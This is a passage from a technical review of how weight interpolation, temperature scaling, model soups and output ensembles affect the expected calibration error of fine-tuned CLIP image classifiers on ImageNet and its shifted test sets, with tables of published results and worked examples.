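End-to-end fine-tuning looks less favourable. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, Oh and colleagues report that the zero-shot model had an accuracy of 50.0% and an ECE of 0.097, so its average confidence was at most 0.60. Their fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 44.0% and an ECE of 0.300, so its average confidence was 0.74 if it was overconfident in every bin. The same calculation for ObjectNet gives at most 0.62 for the zero-shot model and 0.80 for the fine-tuned one, which was again slightly less accurate. The less accurate endpoint therefore seems more confident on both test sets, though these are softmax confidences and the margins could differ.

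### ECE after interpolation

Oh and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet:

- Standard fine-tuning is the end-to-end kind, for 10 epochs, or passes through the training images.
- LP-FT first trains a new linear classifier for 5 epochs with the encoder fixed, and then trains both for another 5.
- FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", continues CLIP's original image-text training with captions made from the class names, and updates both encoders.
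- CaRot, their own method, adds an orthogonality term and self-distillation to this image-text training, much as in their experiment on small networks.

They then averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the zero-shot model:

| Model | Accuracy, mean of five shifts (%) | ECE, mean of five shifts | Accuracy, ImageNet (%) | ECE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.39 | 0.0736 | 68.33 | 0.0570 |
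| Standard fine-tuning | 57.50 | 0.2186 | 81.53 | 0.0884 |
| Standard, interpolated | 62.36 | 0.1209 | 81.96 | 0.0714 |
| LP-FT | 59.92 | 0.1468 | 82.47 | 0.0505 |
| LP-FT, interpolated | 61.63 | 0.1395 | 82.63 | 0.0510 |
| FLYP | 59.40 | 0.1836 | 82.69 | 0.0635 |
| FLYP, interpolated | 63.42 | 0.1530 | 82.53 | 0.0773 |
| CaRot | 62.55 | 0.0791 | 83.13 | 0.0470 |
| CaRot, interpolated | 63.81 | 0.0791 | 82.36 | 0.0427 |

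With standard fine-tuning, interpolation cut the mean ECE on shifted data by almost half. The averaged model was about 4 points more accurate than the zero-shot model, but its ECE was still about 1.6 times as high.

Calibration improved less for the other methods. Mean ECE fell by 0.031 for FLYP and 0.007 for LP-FT. It did not change for CaRot, although accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Interpolated FLYP was also more accurate than interpolated standard fine-tuning but worse calibrated. Interpolation can therefore improve accuracy without improving calibration, at least as measured by ECE.

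Interpolation lowered the ECE of the standard and FLYP models on each of the five shifts. LP-FT's ECE stayed the same on ImageNetV2, at about 0.089, and fell slightly on the other four. CaRot's fell on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but rose on the other three. Apart from CaRot, no interpolated model had a lower ECE than the zero-shot model on any shift. Of the rest, LP-FT came closest, with 0.056 on ImageNet-R against the zero-shot model's 0.054.

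On ImageNet itself, interpolation raised FLYP's ECE from 0.0635 to 0.0773, which is worse than either endpoint. ECE alone does not show whether the averaged model was overconfident or underconfident, but overconfidence seems more likely because the model's errors on the shifted test sets follow nearly the same pattern as those of the fine-tuned FLYP model.

Oh and colleagues write that they chose the α with the lowest ImageNet ECE for each method, but three of their four results do not fit this rule. The zero-shot model, at α = 0, has a lower ImageNet ECE than the interpolated models for standard fine-tuning and FLYP. For LP-FT, the fine-tuned model, at α = 1, has a slightly lower ECE than the interpolated one. If they had included both endpoints in the search and used the same test images, they would have chosen those endpoints. Leaving out the endpoints would not fully explain FLYP's result,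 since values of α close to 0 or 1 should give almost the same ECE as the endpoints. They may have tried only a few widely spaced values, or chosen α on different images.

The two tables of interpolated results do not list the chosen values of α, which probably differ between methods. LP-FT may have changed so little because its α was close to 1, not because interpolation works badly for it. The tables also give only one point per method, which is not enough to tell where on the path ECE is lowest or whether that point is near the one with the highest accuracy. Nam and colleagues tested six values of α between 0.5 and 1 but reported only accuracy for these averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was highest at α = 0.9, while mean accuracy over four shifted test sets was still rising as α fell to 0.5.

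### How much of the fall in ECE comes from accuracy

When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it can fall because confidence falls, accuracy rises, or both. For example, if accuracy rises by 5 percentage points and average confidence stays the same, ECE falls by 0.05.

Oh and colleagues do not tabulate average confidence, but under this assumption one can estimate it by adding ECE to accuracy. For standard fine-tuning, interpolation then had these effects, in percentage points:

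| Test set | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Estimated change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.0 | −6.0 | −4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | +7.1 | −4.2 | +2.9 |
| ImageNet-A | +7.9 | −14.9 | −7.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +4.1 | −11.5 | −7.5 |
| ObjectNet | +4.3 | −12.3 | −8.0 |
| Mean | +4.9 | −9.8 | −4.9 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

By this estimate, about half of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence, but the split varies a lot between test sets. On ImageNetV2, nearly all of the fall comes from lower confidence. On ImageNet-R, confidence seems to have risen, so higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement.

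LP-FT gained 1.7 points of accuracy and its ECE fell by 0.7 points, while FLYP gained 4.0 points and its ECE fell by 3.1. On the same assumption, average confidence rose by about 1 point for both methods. CaRot's ECE did not change, which implies that its confidence rose by as much as its accuracy, about 1.3 points.

These estimates are rough because they assume that no bins are underconfident. If some are, a model's average confidence is lower than its accuracy plus ECE. The assumption is fairly safe for the standard fine-tuned model, given how overconfident Lin and colleagues found a similar one to be, but less safe for the averaged models. If some of their bins were underconfident, interpolation lowered confidence more than the estimates suggest, and confidence may have fallen even for LP-FT and FLYP.

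The calculation implies that part of the calibration gain is the accuracy gain counted a second time. Anything that makes an overconfident model more accurate without making it more confident lowers its ECE. Accuracy and ECE should therefore improve together after interpolation, even if better calibration did not contribute to the accuracy gain. Only the fall in confidence is a separate effect, and temperature scaling can also lower confidence.

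### Does a more overconfident endpoint gain more?

Across the four methods that Oh and colleagues tested, the worse calibrated the fine-tuned model was on shifted data, the more accuracy interpolation added:

| Fine-tuning method | ECE before interpolation | Accuracy gained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.219 | 4.9 |
| FLYP | 0.184 | 4.0 |
| LP-FT | 0.147 | 1.7 |
| CaRot | 0.079 | 1.3 |

The less accurate a fine-tuned model was on the shifts, the more accuracy it gained from interpolation. CaRot started 5 points above standard fine-tuning, but after interpolation all four models were within about 2 points of each other. The methods that gained most may have had more lost accuracy to recover, so their larger gains don't necessarily show that interpolation improves accuracy by correcting overconfidence.

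Nam and colleagues found the same pattern with α fixed. Their method, Lipsum-FT, limits how much fine-tuning changes the similarity scores between images and random strings of text, which keeps the model closer to the original CLIP. Its ECE averaged 0.064 over four shifted versions of ImageNet, about half the 0.134 of standard fine-tuning. Averaging the fine-tuned model equally with the zero-shot model raised accuracy on these shifts from 57.1% to 63.5% after standard fine-tuning, but only from 62.7% to 63.7% after Lipsum-FT.

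The two averages are almost equally accurate, although one of the fine-tuned models had twice the ECE of the other. This comparison gives little support to the idea that an overconfident endpoint badly harms the average. It does not rule out some harm, since the fine-tuned models also differ in what their encoders learned, and each might work better with a different α.

### Differences between papers

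ECE values from different papers are not comparable here, even for the same kind of CLIP model. For standard fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues report an ECE of 0.147 on ImageNetV2, about twice the 0.075 that Nam and colleagues found. On ImageNet Sketch, Oh and colleagues report 0.254, and Nam and colleagues report 0.159.

Differences in training cannot fully explain this, because the papers also disagree about the zero-shot model, which had no further training. Its accuracy on ImageNet is about 68% in both, but its ECE is 0.057 in one and 0.019 in the other. The results for Lipsum-FT differ as well:

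| Lipsum-FT model | Accuracy in both papers (%) | ECE, Oh and colleagues | ECE, Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.3 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| ImageNetV2 | 73.6 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-R | 75.9 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.9 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 51.4 | 0.102 | 0.088 |

The accuracies agree to one decimal place on all five test sets, so much of the disagreement in ECE probably comes from how each group computed the probabilities or the ECE. For example, the groups may have used different bins or scaled the cosine similarities by different factors.

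The gap between the papers is even larger for standard fine-tuning, so training probably matters too. Both groups trained for about 10 epochs, but Oh and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high. Their fine-tuned model may therefore have been unusually overconfident, and interpolation might lower ECE by much less than 0.098 after fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. Across the five training runs by Nam and colleagues, the ECE of standard fine-tuning on each ImageNet test set had a standard deviation of at most 0.002. If the models of Oh and colleagues vary about as much, chance differences between training runs could not explain the improvement for standard fine-tuning or FLYP. LP-FT's drop of 0.007 is also larger than this variation, but small enough that a different binning rule might remove it.

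## Interpolation compared with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy, but it lowers a fine-tuned CLIP model's ECE on shifted data about as much as interpolation does, and sometimes more. Apparently nobody has published results for interpolated CLIP models with a fitted temperature, so whether interpolation would still improve calibration after temperature scaling is untested. Judging by existing results, some of the gain would probably remain.

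### Four versions of each model

A clean test needs the ECE of four versions of the same model, measured on the same images:

- the fine-tuned model
- the fine-tuned model with a fitted temperature
- the interpolated model
- the interpolated model with its own fitted temperature

The difference between the two models with fitted temperatures is the part of the gain that temperature scaling cannot supply.

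The interpolated model needs its own temperature because averaging changes confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) shows this for output ensembles on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble's best temperature was consistently lower than its members'. When an ensemble averages probabilities, its confidence on an image cannot exceed the average of its members' confidences. If the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must be underconfident overall. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also reports that fitting a temperature to each member could improve the members' calibration without improving the ensemble's. The limit on confidence doesn't necessarily hold for weight averages, but a temperature fitted to the fine-tuned model could easily be wrong for them too.

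These temperatures would come from reference data, as usual, but it would also help to fit a separate temperature on part of each shifted test set and measure ECE on the rest. If a model does better than chance, some temperature makes its average confidence equal its accuracy. Any ECE that this temperature removes came from a wrong overall scale, and the remaining ECE comes from confidence that is too high on some images and too low on others.

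The test should also include negative log-likelihood or the Brier score, adjusted for differences in accuracy, because ECE does not measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

If interpolation's calibration advantage disappears once both models have temperatures fitted on ImageNet, then interpolation improved calibration only by shrinking the logits. If the advantage disappears only when the temperatures are fitted on the shifted data, then interpolation made a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs more suitable for sketches or paintings. That would be useful because labelled sketches are usually unavailable. If the advantage remains after both corrections, then the interpolated model distributes its confidence better among images.

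### Results for CLIP on ImageNet

Oh and colleagues measured three of the four versions. They chose each temperature by its ECE on ImageNet, which is also how they say they chose α. The mean ECE over the five shifted test sets was:

| Fine-tuning method | Uncorrected | With temperature scaling | With interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2186 | 0.1259 | 0.1209 |
| LP-FT | 0.1468 | 0.0979 | 0.1395 |
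| FLYP | 0.1836 | 0.1217 | 0.1530 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.0914 | 0.0998 | not reported |
| CaRot | 0.0791 | 0.0931 | 0.0791 |

For standard fine-tuning, temperature scaling and interpolation performed almost equally well on average. Temperature scaling did better on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, interpolation did better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and they were nearly level on sketches. For LP-FT and FLYP, temperature scaling had the lower ECE on all five test sets. It also did better on ImageNet for all three methods. With standard fine-tuning, temperature scaling reduced ImageNet ECE from 0.088 to 0.046, while interpolation reduced it to 0.071.

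Interpolation reduces ECE partly by raising accuracy, whereas temperature scaling changes only confidence. Assuming the standard fine-tuned model is overconfident in every bin, temperature scaling lowered its average confidence by about 9 points and interpolation by about 5, so temperature scaling made the larger correction to confidence.

However, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of CaRot and Lipsum-FT. Oh and colleagues attribute CaRot's result to its training, which already adjusts confidence separately for each image. A more specific explanation is that CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet but overconfident on most of the shifted data, so a temperature fitted on ImageNet would be below 1 and raise confidence everywhere. Consistent with this, CaRot's ECE fell from 0.058 to 0.044 on ImageNet-R but rose on the other four test sets.

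Their experiments with the strength of self-distillation, the part of CaRot's training that curbs overconfidence, support this explanation:

| Strength of self-distillation | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 (used for CaRot) | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.078 |

ECE on ImageNet falls and then rises, while ECE on the shifted data keeps falling. The ImageNet pattern is what one would expect if the model went from overconfident to underconfident. At the strength with the lowest ImageNet ECE, the shifted ECE is 0.100, close to CaRot's 0.093 after temperature scaling. In both cases, good calibration on ImageNet means worse calibration on the shifted data.

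The zero-shot model's row in the same table of temperature-scaled results in Oh and colleagues' paper is unreliable. All seven of its values are identical to FLYP's, almost certainly because of a copying error.

*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) documents miscalibration in zero-shot CLIP and corrects for it with temperature scaling, so the zero-shot end of the interpolation path should have a fitted temperature too. This in effect replaces the scale factor that CLIP learned in pretraining. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports that, after temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models had lower negative log-likelihood than other models of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports the same pattern.

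The zero-shot model's advantage thus does not come only from scale, and an interpolated model might keep some of it. However, neither work tested interpolated models.

### A forecast for the missing combination

Oh and colleagues' numbers give a rough forecast of how temperature scaling would affect the interpolated models. For standard fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP, temperature scaling lowered the mean ECE on shifted data by almost exactly the uncorrected model's ECE on ImageNet. For instance, if a model is overconfident by 9 points on ImageNet, the fitted temperature should lower its confidence there by about 9 points, and it seems to have had a similar effect on the shifted data.

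One can therefore estimate the corrected ECE by subtracting a model's ImageNet ECE from its shifted ECE:

| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned + temperature, estimated | Fine-tuned + temperature, measured | Interpolated + temperature, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.050 |
| LP-FT | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| FLYP | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.076 |

By this estimate, the interpolated models would stay ahead after both sides were corrected, by a large margin for standard fine-tuning, a moderate one for FLYP and only about 0.01 for LP-FT.

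The forecast could easily be wrong. Three agreements are not many, and they may be partly luck, since temperature scaling still left ECEs of about 0.04 to 0.05 on ImageNet. The subtraction also works only for models that are overconfident on ImageNet. For CaRot it gives 0.032, about a third of the measured value. The interpolated models probably are overconfident on ImageNet. If the one from standard fine-tuning were underconfident, its average confidence would be about 0.75, roughly the same as on the shifted data, and it would be odd if confidence did not fall at all on harder images. But some bins could be overconfident and others underconfident, which would make the estimates for the interpolated models too low.

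There is also a theoretical reason to expect some of the gain to remain after temperature scaling. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores class A 4 logits above class B. If the zero-shot model scores A 2 logits above B, an equal average of the logits puts A 3 above B. If the zero-shot model instead scores A 2 logits below B, the average puts A only 1 above B. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most where the two models disagree, and those are probably the images on which the fine-tuned model is most often wrong. A single temperature would divide the fine-tuned model's lead of 4 by the same number in both cases. This argument is exact for averages of logits but only approximate for averages of weights.

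In the nearest existing experiment, Wortsman and colleagues temperature-scaled models, averaged their weights into soups, and measured the ECE of the soups. This does not settle the question, because the soups contained only fine-tuned models and scaling each model before averaging is different from scaling the averaged model.

### Why one temperature does not suit every dataset

Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature to their fine-tuned CLIP model on ImageNet, after which its average confidence there roughly matched its accuracy. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was still above 0.6 and its accuracy was below 0.4, so its ECE was above 0.2.

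A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's preferred class always leads by 4 logits on photographs, where the model is right 88% of the time, and by 3 logits on sketches, where it is right 62% of the time. Before correction, its confidence is 0.98 on photographs and 0.95 on sketches.

| Temperature | Confidence on photographs (accuracy 0.88) | Confidence on sketches (accuracy 0.62) |
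|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A temperature of 2 is right for photographs, but sketches need a temperature of 6, because the top class's lead over the others shrinks much less than the model's accuracy does. Using 6 for everything would make the model badly underconfident on photographs. Interpolation could bring the two temperatures closer together by making accuracy fall less from photographs to sketches. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the standard way, its mean accuracy was 24 points lower on the shifted datasets than on ImageNet, and interpolation narrowed this gap to just under 20 points.

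Fitting one temperature to a mixture of datasets does not correct miscalibration on the individual datasets, but it can hide it. With equal numbers of photographs and sketches, a temperature of 3 gives an average confidence of 0.76 and an average accuracy of 0.75. The confidences for photographs and sketches both fall between 0.7 and 0.8, so if they share a bin, ECE for the mixture is only 0.01. ECE is 0.09 for photographs alone and 0.11 for sketches alone.

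In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), Yu, Bates and colleagues tested temperature scaling on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, giving 76 datasets with the original photographs included. A single temperature fitted to all the datasets together calibrated a ResNet-50 well on the mixture but not on individual datasets. Fitting a separate temperature to each dataset calibrated it well on every one.

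Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, makes use of this without being told which dataset a new image comes from. It has three steps:

1. It fits a temperature to each of several labelled datasets.
2. It trains a linear regression to predict the temperature of an image's dataset from the network's features for that image.
3. It predicts a temperature for each new image and divides the image's logits by it.

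On individual corruptions that Yu and colleagues left out of the fitting, the ResNet-50's mean ECE was 0.069 without correction, 0.057 with one temperature and 0.046 with their method. The improvement over one temperature was much larger on microscope images of cells from new experiments, where a ResNet-50's ECE fell from 0.138 to 0.053. It was tiny for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, where ECE fell from 0.040 to 0.039. They did not test CLIP or interpolated models, and their method needs labelled data from several distributions, which people who fine-tune on ImageNet alone don't have.

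Fitting a separate temperature for each corruption worked on all of them, which suggests that these networks' miscalibration under shift came mostly from the scale of their logits. If the same is true of fine-tuned CLIP, temperatures fitted on each shifted test set would remove most of the ECE from both the fine-tuned and the interpolated model. Interpolation's remaining benefit for calibration would then be that a temperature fitted on ImageNet works better on other data for interpolated models than for fine-tuned ones.

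A temperature fitted on reference data still helps, even if it doesn't correct enough. In Oh and colleagues' results, it cut the standard fine-tuned model's mean shifted ECE by 42%. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* also reports that temperatures fitted on reference data lowered CLIP models' calibration error on ImageNet-A, while other kinds of models showed no clear improvement.

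### Calibration on reference data and on shifted data

The most extensive recent comparison is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs and assessing breast density in mammograms. The tasks involved realistic shifts, such as a new location, scanner or patient population. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, large pretrained networks such as CLIP. The study combined five ways of training with ten ways of correcting confidence afterwards. It did not include weight averages of pretrained and fine-tuned models.

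Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated on shifted data, whichever correction the researchers applied. After a further test, they attributed this to pretraining rather than model size. Corrections fitted after training still helped these models.

For single models, adding some irrelevant images when fitting the correction improved calibration on shifted data the most. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one close-up photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, and the same textures worked for wildlife and for medical scans. With the textures, simple temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. Among models that started from foundation models, it gave the best average of reference and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. None of a task's classes is correct for a texture, so the textures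 presumably raise the temperature and lower confidence on all images.

The improvement on shifted data often came with worse calibration on the reference data, as in the example with photographs and sketches. A low ECE on shifted data may therefore show only that a model is less confident everywhere, so a comparison of interpolation with temperature scaling should report ECE on both kinds of data. Interpolation did not worsen calibration on the reference data after standard fine-tuning, but after FLYP it raised ECE on ImageNet.

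The same trade-off appeared in output ensembles of three models. Fitting temperatures to the members before combining them gave lower ECE on shifted data, while fitting one temperature to the ensemble often gave lower ECE on reference data. Ensembles of calibrated members may be underconfident on reference data, which would explain both results, because that underconfidence would offset some of the overconfidence that the shift causes. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, even on shifted data, perhaps because it lowered their confidence too far.

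### A separate scale for each image

Prompt tuning of CLIP is an especially clear example of why one temperature may not be enough. It learns only a few vectors, placed before the class names in the captions, and usually leaves the encoders unchanged. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found that the resulting models were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new classes. A temperature fitted on the tuning classes would raise confidence, making the overconfidence on new classes worse.

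Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, instead give every image its own scale, based on how far tuning has moved the logits for that image. With f₀ for the original model's logits, f₁ for the tuned model's and K for the number of classes, they compute

z = (1/K) · Σₖ |f₁ₖ − f₀ₖ|

and multiply the tuned logits by

γ = 1.10 · exp(−15z)

Multiplying by γ is the same as using a temperature of 1/γ. The logits in z are cosine similarities before CLIP's scale factor is applied, so z is small. An image with z = 0.02 gets γ = 0.81, or a temperature of 1.23. If z is below about 0.006, γ is above 1 and the correction raises confidence. The correction never changes the predicted class. The method needs no labels for the shifted data, because the two constants stay the same for every dataset.

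Lv and colleagues arrived at this rule by tracking a prompt-tuned model as it trained on a dataset of car photographs. Its accuracy on the tuning classes levelled off, but z kept growing and ECE eventually rose with it. On new classes, accuracy declined late in training while z and ECE increased. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association. If the later weight changes raise confidence more than accuracy, interpolating back towards the original model might undo some of the harm to calibration with little loss of accuracy.

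They tested five prompt-tuning methods. Their correction lowered mean ECE from 0.042 to 0.033 on data with a shift in image style, and from 0.053 to 0.042 on new classes. The new-class result includes an optional step that squares γ whenever it is below 0.9 or above 1. Without that step, mean ECE was 0.049, so the squaring produced more than half of the improvement.

The evidence that a separate scale for each image beats a single temperature is weak. Lv and colleagues compared the two only on the classes used for tuning, where mean ECE was 0.044 without correction, 0.033 with per-image scaling and 0.030 with temperature scaling. They did not report temperature scaling on shifted data, where per-image scaling should help most.

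The measure z would also increase if tuning raised all the logits for an image by the same amount, even though the probabilities would stay the same. The correction would then lower the model's confidence for no reason. Subtracting each model's mean logit before computing z would avoid this.

Shift-Aware Calibration would still be a useful baseline in a test of interpolation, because both methods use the original and fine-tuned models and neither needs labelled shifted data. Shift-Aware Calibration runs both models on every image, whereas interpolation produces a single model that runs once. If it matched the ECE of an interpolated model with a fitted temperature, comparing the two models' outputs would be enough to get the calibration gain without averaging their weights.

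## Calibration under other kinds of averaging

Interpolation could improve calibration because averaging weights does so in general, or because one of the two models is the well-calibrated zero-shot model. Averaging the weights of only fine-tuned models improves calibration slightly or not at all, which suggests that including the zero-shot model matters. Averaging models' outputs rather than their weights usually lowers confidence, which helps overconfident models but can harm calibrated ones.

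### Soups of fine-tuned models

In their 2022 paper on model soups, Wortsman and colleagues took 20 CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned with different random seeds but identical settings, because settings can also affect calibration. They averaged the models' weights into a soup and their logits into an output ensemble. They measured ECE using bins with equal numbers of predictions, as Roelofs and colleagues recommend.

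The soup and the ensemble were both more accurate than single models, but only the ensemble was better calibrated. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that soups fail to improve calibration "substantially", which leaves room for a small gain.)

The soup's accuracy rose, but its ECE did not fall much. If the models were overconfident in every bin, the soup's average confidence must have risen nearly as much as its accuracy. The earlier estimate from Oh and colleagues' results suggests that interpolating a standard fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model instead lowered confidence on shifted data. A soup seems to lack the calibration gain that comes from lower confidence, although interpolation did not seem to lower confidence after LP-FT or FLYP either.

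Wortsman and colleagues also calibrated each of the 20 models with temperature scaling before combining them, which did not change the accuracy of the soup or the ensemble. This is unsurprising, because models that differ only in their seed should need almost the same temperature, and a shared temperature rescales the logits of the soup and the ensemble without changing any prediction. The result is therefore not evidence about WiSE-FT, whose two endpoints may need very different temperatures.

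A soup has no zero-shot endpoint, but it can still lie closer to the pretrained weights than its members do. Write each member's weights as θ0 + dᵢ, where θ0 is the common starting point and dᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made. The soup is then θ0 plus the average of the dᵢ. If all 20 changes have the same length and every pair of them meets at an angle φ, the soup's distance from θ0 is

√((1 + 19·cos φ) / 20)

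times a single member's distance. This is 0.72 for an angle of 60 degrees and 0.22 for 90 degrees.

So the soup may have been much nearer to θ0 than any fine-tuned model, without being much better calibrated. Averaging over seeds mostly cancels the changes that differ between runs and keeps those that all runs share. Interpolating towards θ0 shrinks both. If the shared changes cause the overconfidence, only interpolation would reduce it. (By default, Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's encoder with a linear classifier already trained on ImageNet, so θ0 here was probably not quite the zero-shot model.)

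### How output ensembles change confidence

An ensemble that averages probabilities cannot be more confident than its members are on average, because no member gives the ensemble's predicted class a higher probability than its own top class. If all the members have the same top class, the ensemble's confidence equals their average, so averaging reduces confidence only when the members' top classes differ.

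This limit does not apply to averages of logits, which Wortsman and colleagues used. Here are two examples with three classes:

| Logits of the two members | Members' confidence | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) | 0.96 and 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

In the top row, the members prefer different classes, and both averages are much less confident than either member. In the bottom row, the members agree on the best class but not on the runner-up. The average of the logits is more confident than either member because each runner-up gets support from only one of them. *BUMP* (2026) also notes that averaging logits often produces sharper predictions than averaging probabilities.

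An ensemble of logits is therefore not necessarily less confident overall. The improvement Wortsman and colleagues found could have come from lower confidence where members disagreed, from higher accuracy, or from both.

### Ensembles of calibrated models

Lower confidence improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show this for two classes with a score they call the deviation from calibration:

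DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of one class, and Y is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. The first term is the Brier score, and p(1 − p) is what the Brier score would be on average if p were the true probability. DC is zero for a calibrated model, tends to be positive for an overconfident one and tends to be negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average of two models' probabilities, their general formula becomes

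DC(average) = ½·[DC(p₁) + DC(p₂)] − ½·E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

The last term grows as the models disagree more. If both models are calibrated, their average has negative DC unless they always give the same probabilities.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common and two models are each right 80% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.8, and their errors are independent. The models agree on 68% of images, where their average has a confidence of 0.8 but is right 94% of the time. On the other 32%, the average gives each class a probability of 0.5, which is calibrated. The average therefore has an ECE of 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.10, although both models are perfectly calibrated.

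The error arises when the models agree. If both give a class a probability of 0.8, the second model's prediction is extra evidence and should raise confidence, but averaging the probabilities leaves it at 0.8. Averaging the logits gives the same result in this example, so it does not avoid the problem.

Experiments on small images show the same effect:

- Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks separately on each of several small training sets. The ensembles were consistently less confident than their members.
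- They also tested networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and often makes networks underconfident. Averaging predictions made calibration worse. With MC-Dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off, ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.049 to 0.091. With SWAG, which averages the predictions of several sets of weights sampled around an average of the training weights, it rose from 0.033 to 0.055.
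- *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* compares fitting a temperature to each member with fitting one to the whole ensemble on CIFAR-100. For LeNet, a small and inaccurate network, the ensemble's ECE was 0.116 without correction, 0.032 with calibrated members and 0.022 with a temperature for the ensemble. For three larger networks the two corrections gave nearly equal results, between 0.016 and 0.021.
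- *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* reports that calibrating each of four networks on CIFAR-10 made their ensemble's ECE worse. A single temperature chosen for the whole ensemble improved ECE on three of four tasks, but could worsen it on the fourth, which was to classify graphs.

If interpolation worked like an output ensemble, it should help most when the fine-tuned model is very overconfident and hardly at all when it is well calibrated. Consistent with this, across Oh and colleagues' four fine-tuning methods, interpolation lowered mean shifted ECE more when it was higher to begin with. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only four methods and their values of α may differ. The soup experiment also shows that averaging weights does not always affect confidence the way an ensemble does.

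### Why a soup can be calibrated differently from an ensemble

The difference between soups and ensembles is surprising at first, because the two often make similar predictions. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a lemma about this. If Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and the average weights, then

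output of the weight average = average of the members' outputs + a term of order Δ²

They report that the approximation held in their experiments even when they relaxed the requirement that the weights be close together.

A small difference in outputs can matter for calibration even if it hardly affects accuracy. With two classes, confidence is 0.80 when the higher logit leads the other by 1.39, and 0.75 when it leads by 1.10. If a soup's leads were about 0.3 larger than the ensemble's on most images, few predictions would change, but average confidence would be about 5 points higher. Wortsman and colleagues' result suggests that the soup's logits were larger in a similar way, though they do not identify the cause.

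Ramé and colleagues also split the expected squared error of an average of M models into

bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M + a term of order Δ²

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much single runs differ from that average, and the covariance measures how far two runs differ from it in the same direction. Adding more models from the same training procedure reduces the effect of the variance but does not change the bias. If fine-tuning makes every model too confident about the same sketches, a soup of those models will be too.

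The formula assumes that all the models come from the same distribution of training runs. This is true of a soup whose members differ only in their random seeds, but not of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model. Averaging in the zero-shot model can therefore change the bias too, and could correct overconfidence that all the fine-tuned models share.

### Moving averages during fine-tuning

Weight averaging can also take place within one training run. An exponential moving average keeps a second set of weights and updates it after every training step:

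θ_avg ← λ·θ_avg + (1 − λ)·θ_t

where θ_t holds the current weights and λ is slightly below 1. Nam and colleagues tested such averages in the experiments that introduced Lipsum-FT. The values below show the change from ordinary fine-tuning to the moving average for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over five runs:

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 82.8 → 83.0 | 0.034 → 0.027 |
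| ImageNetV2 | 72.6 → 72.6 | 0.075 → 0.068 |
| ImageNet-R | 68.5 → 70.2 | 0.066 → 0.050 |
| ImageNet-A | 39.2 → 39.6 | 0.234 → 0.220 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.0 → 49.4 | 0.159 → 0.142 |

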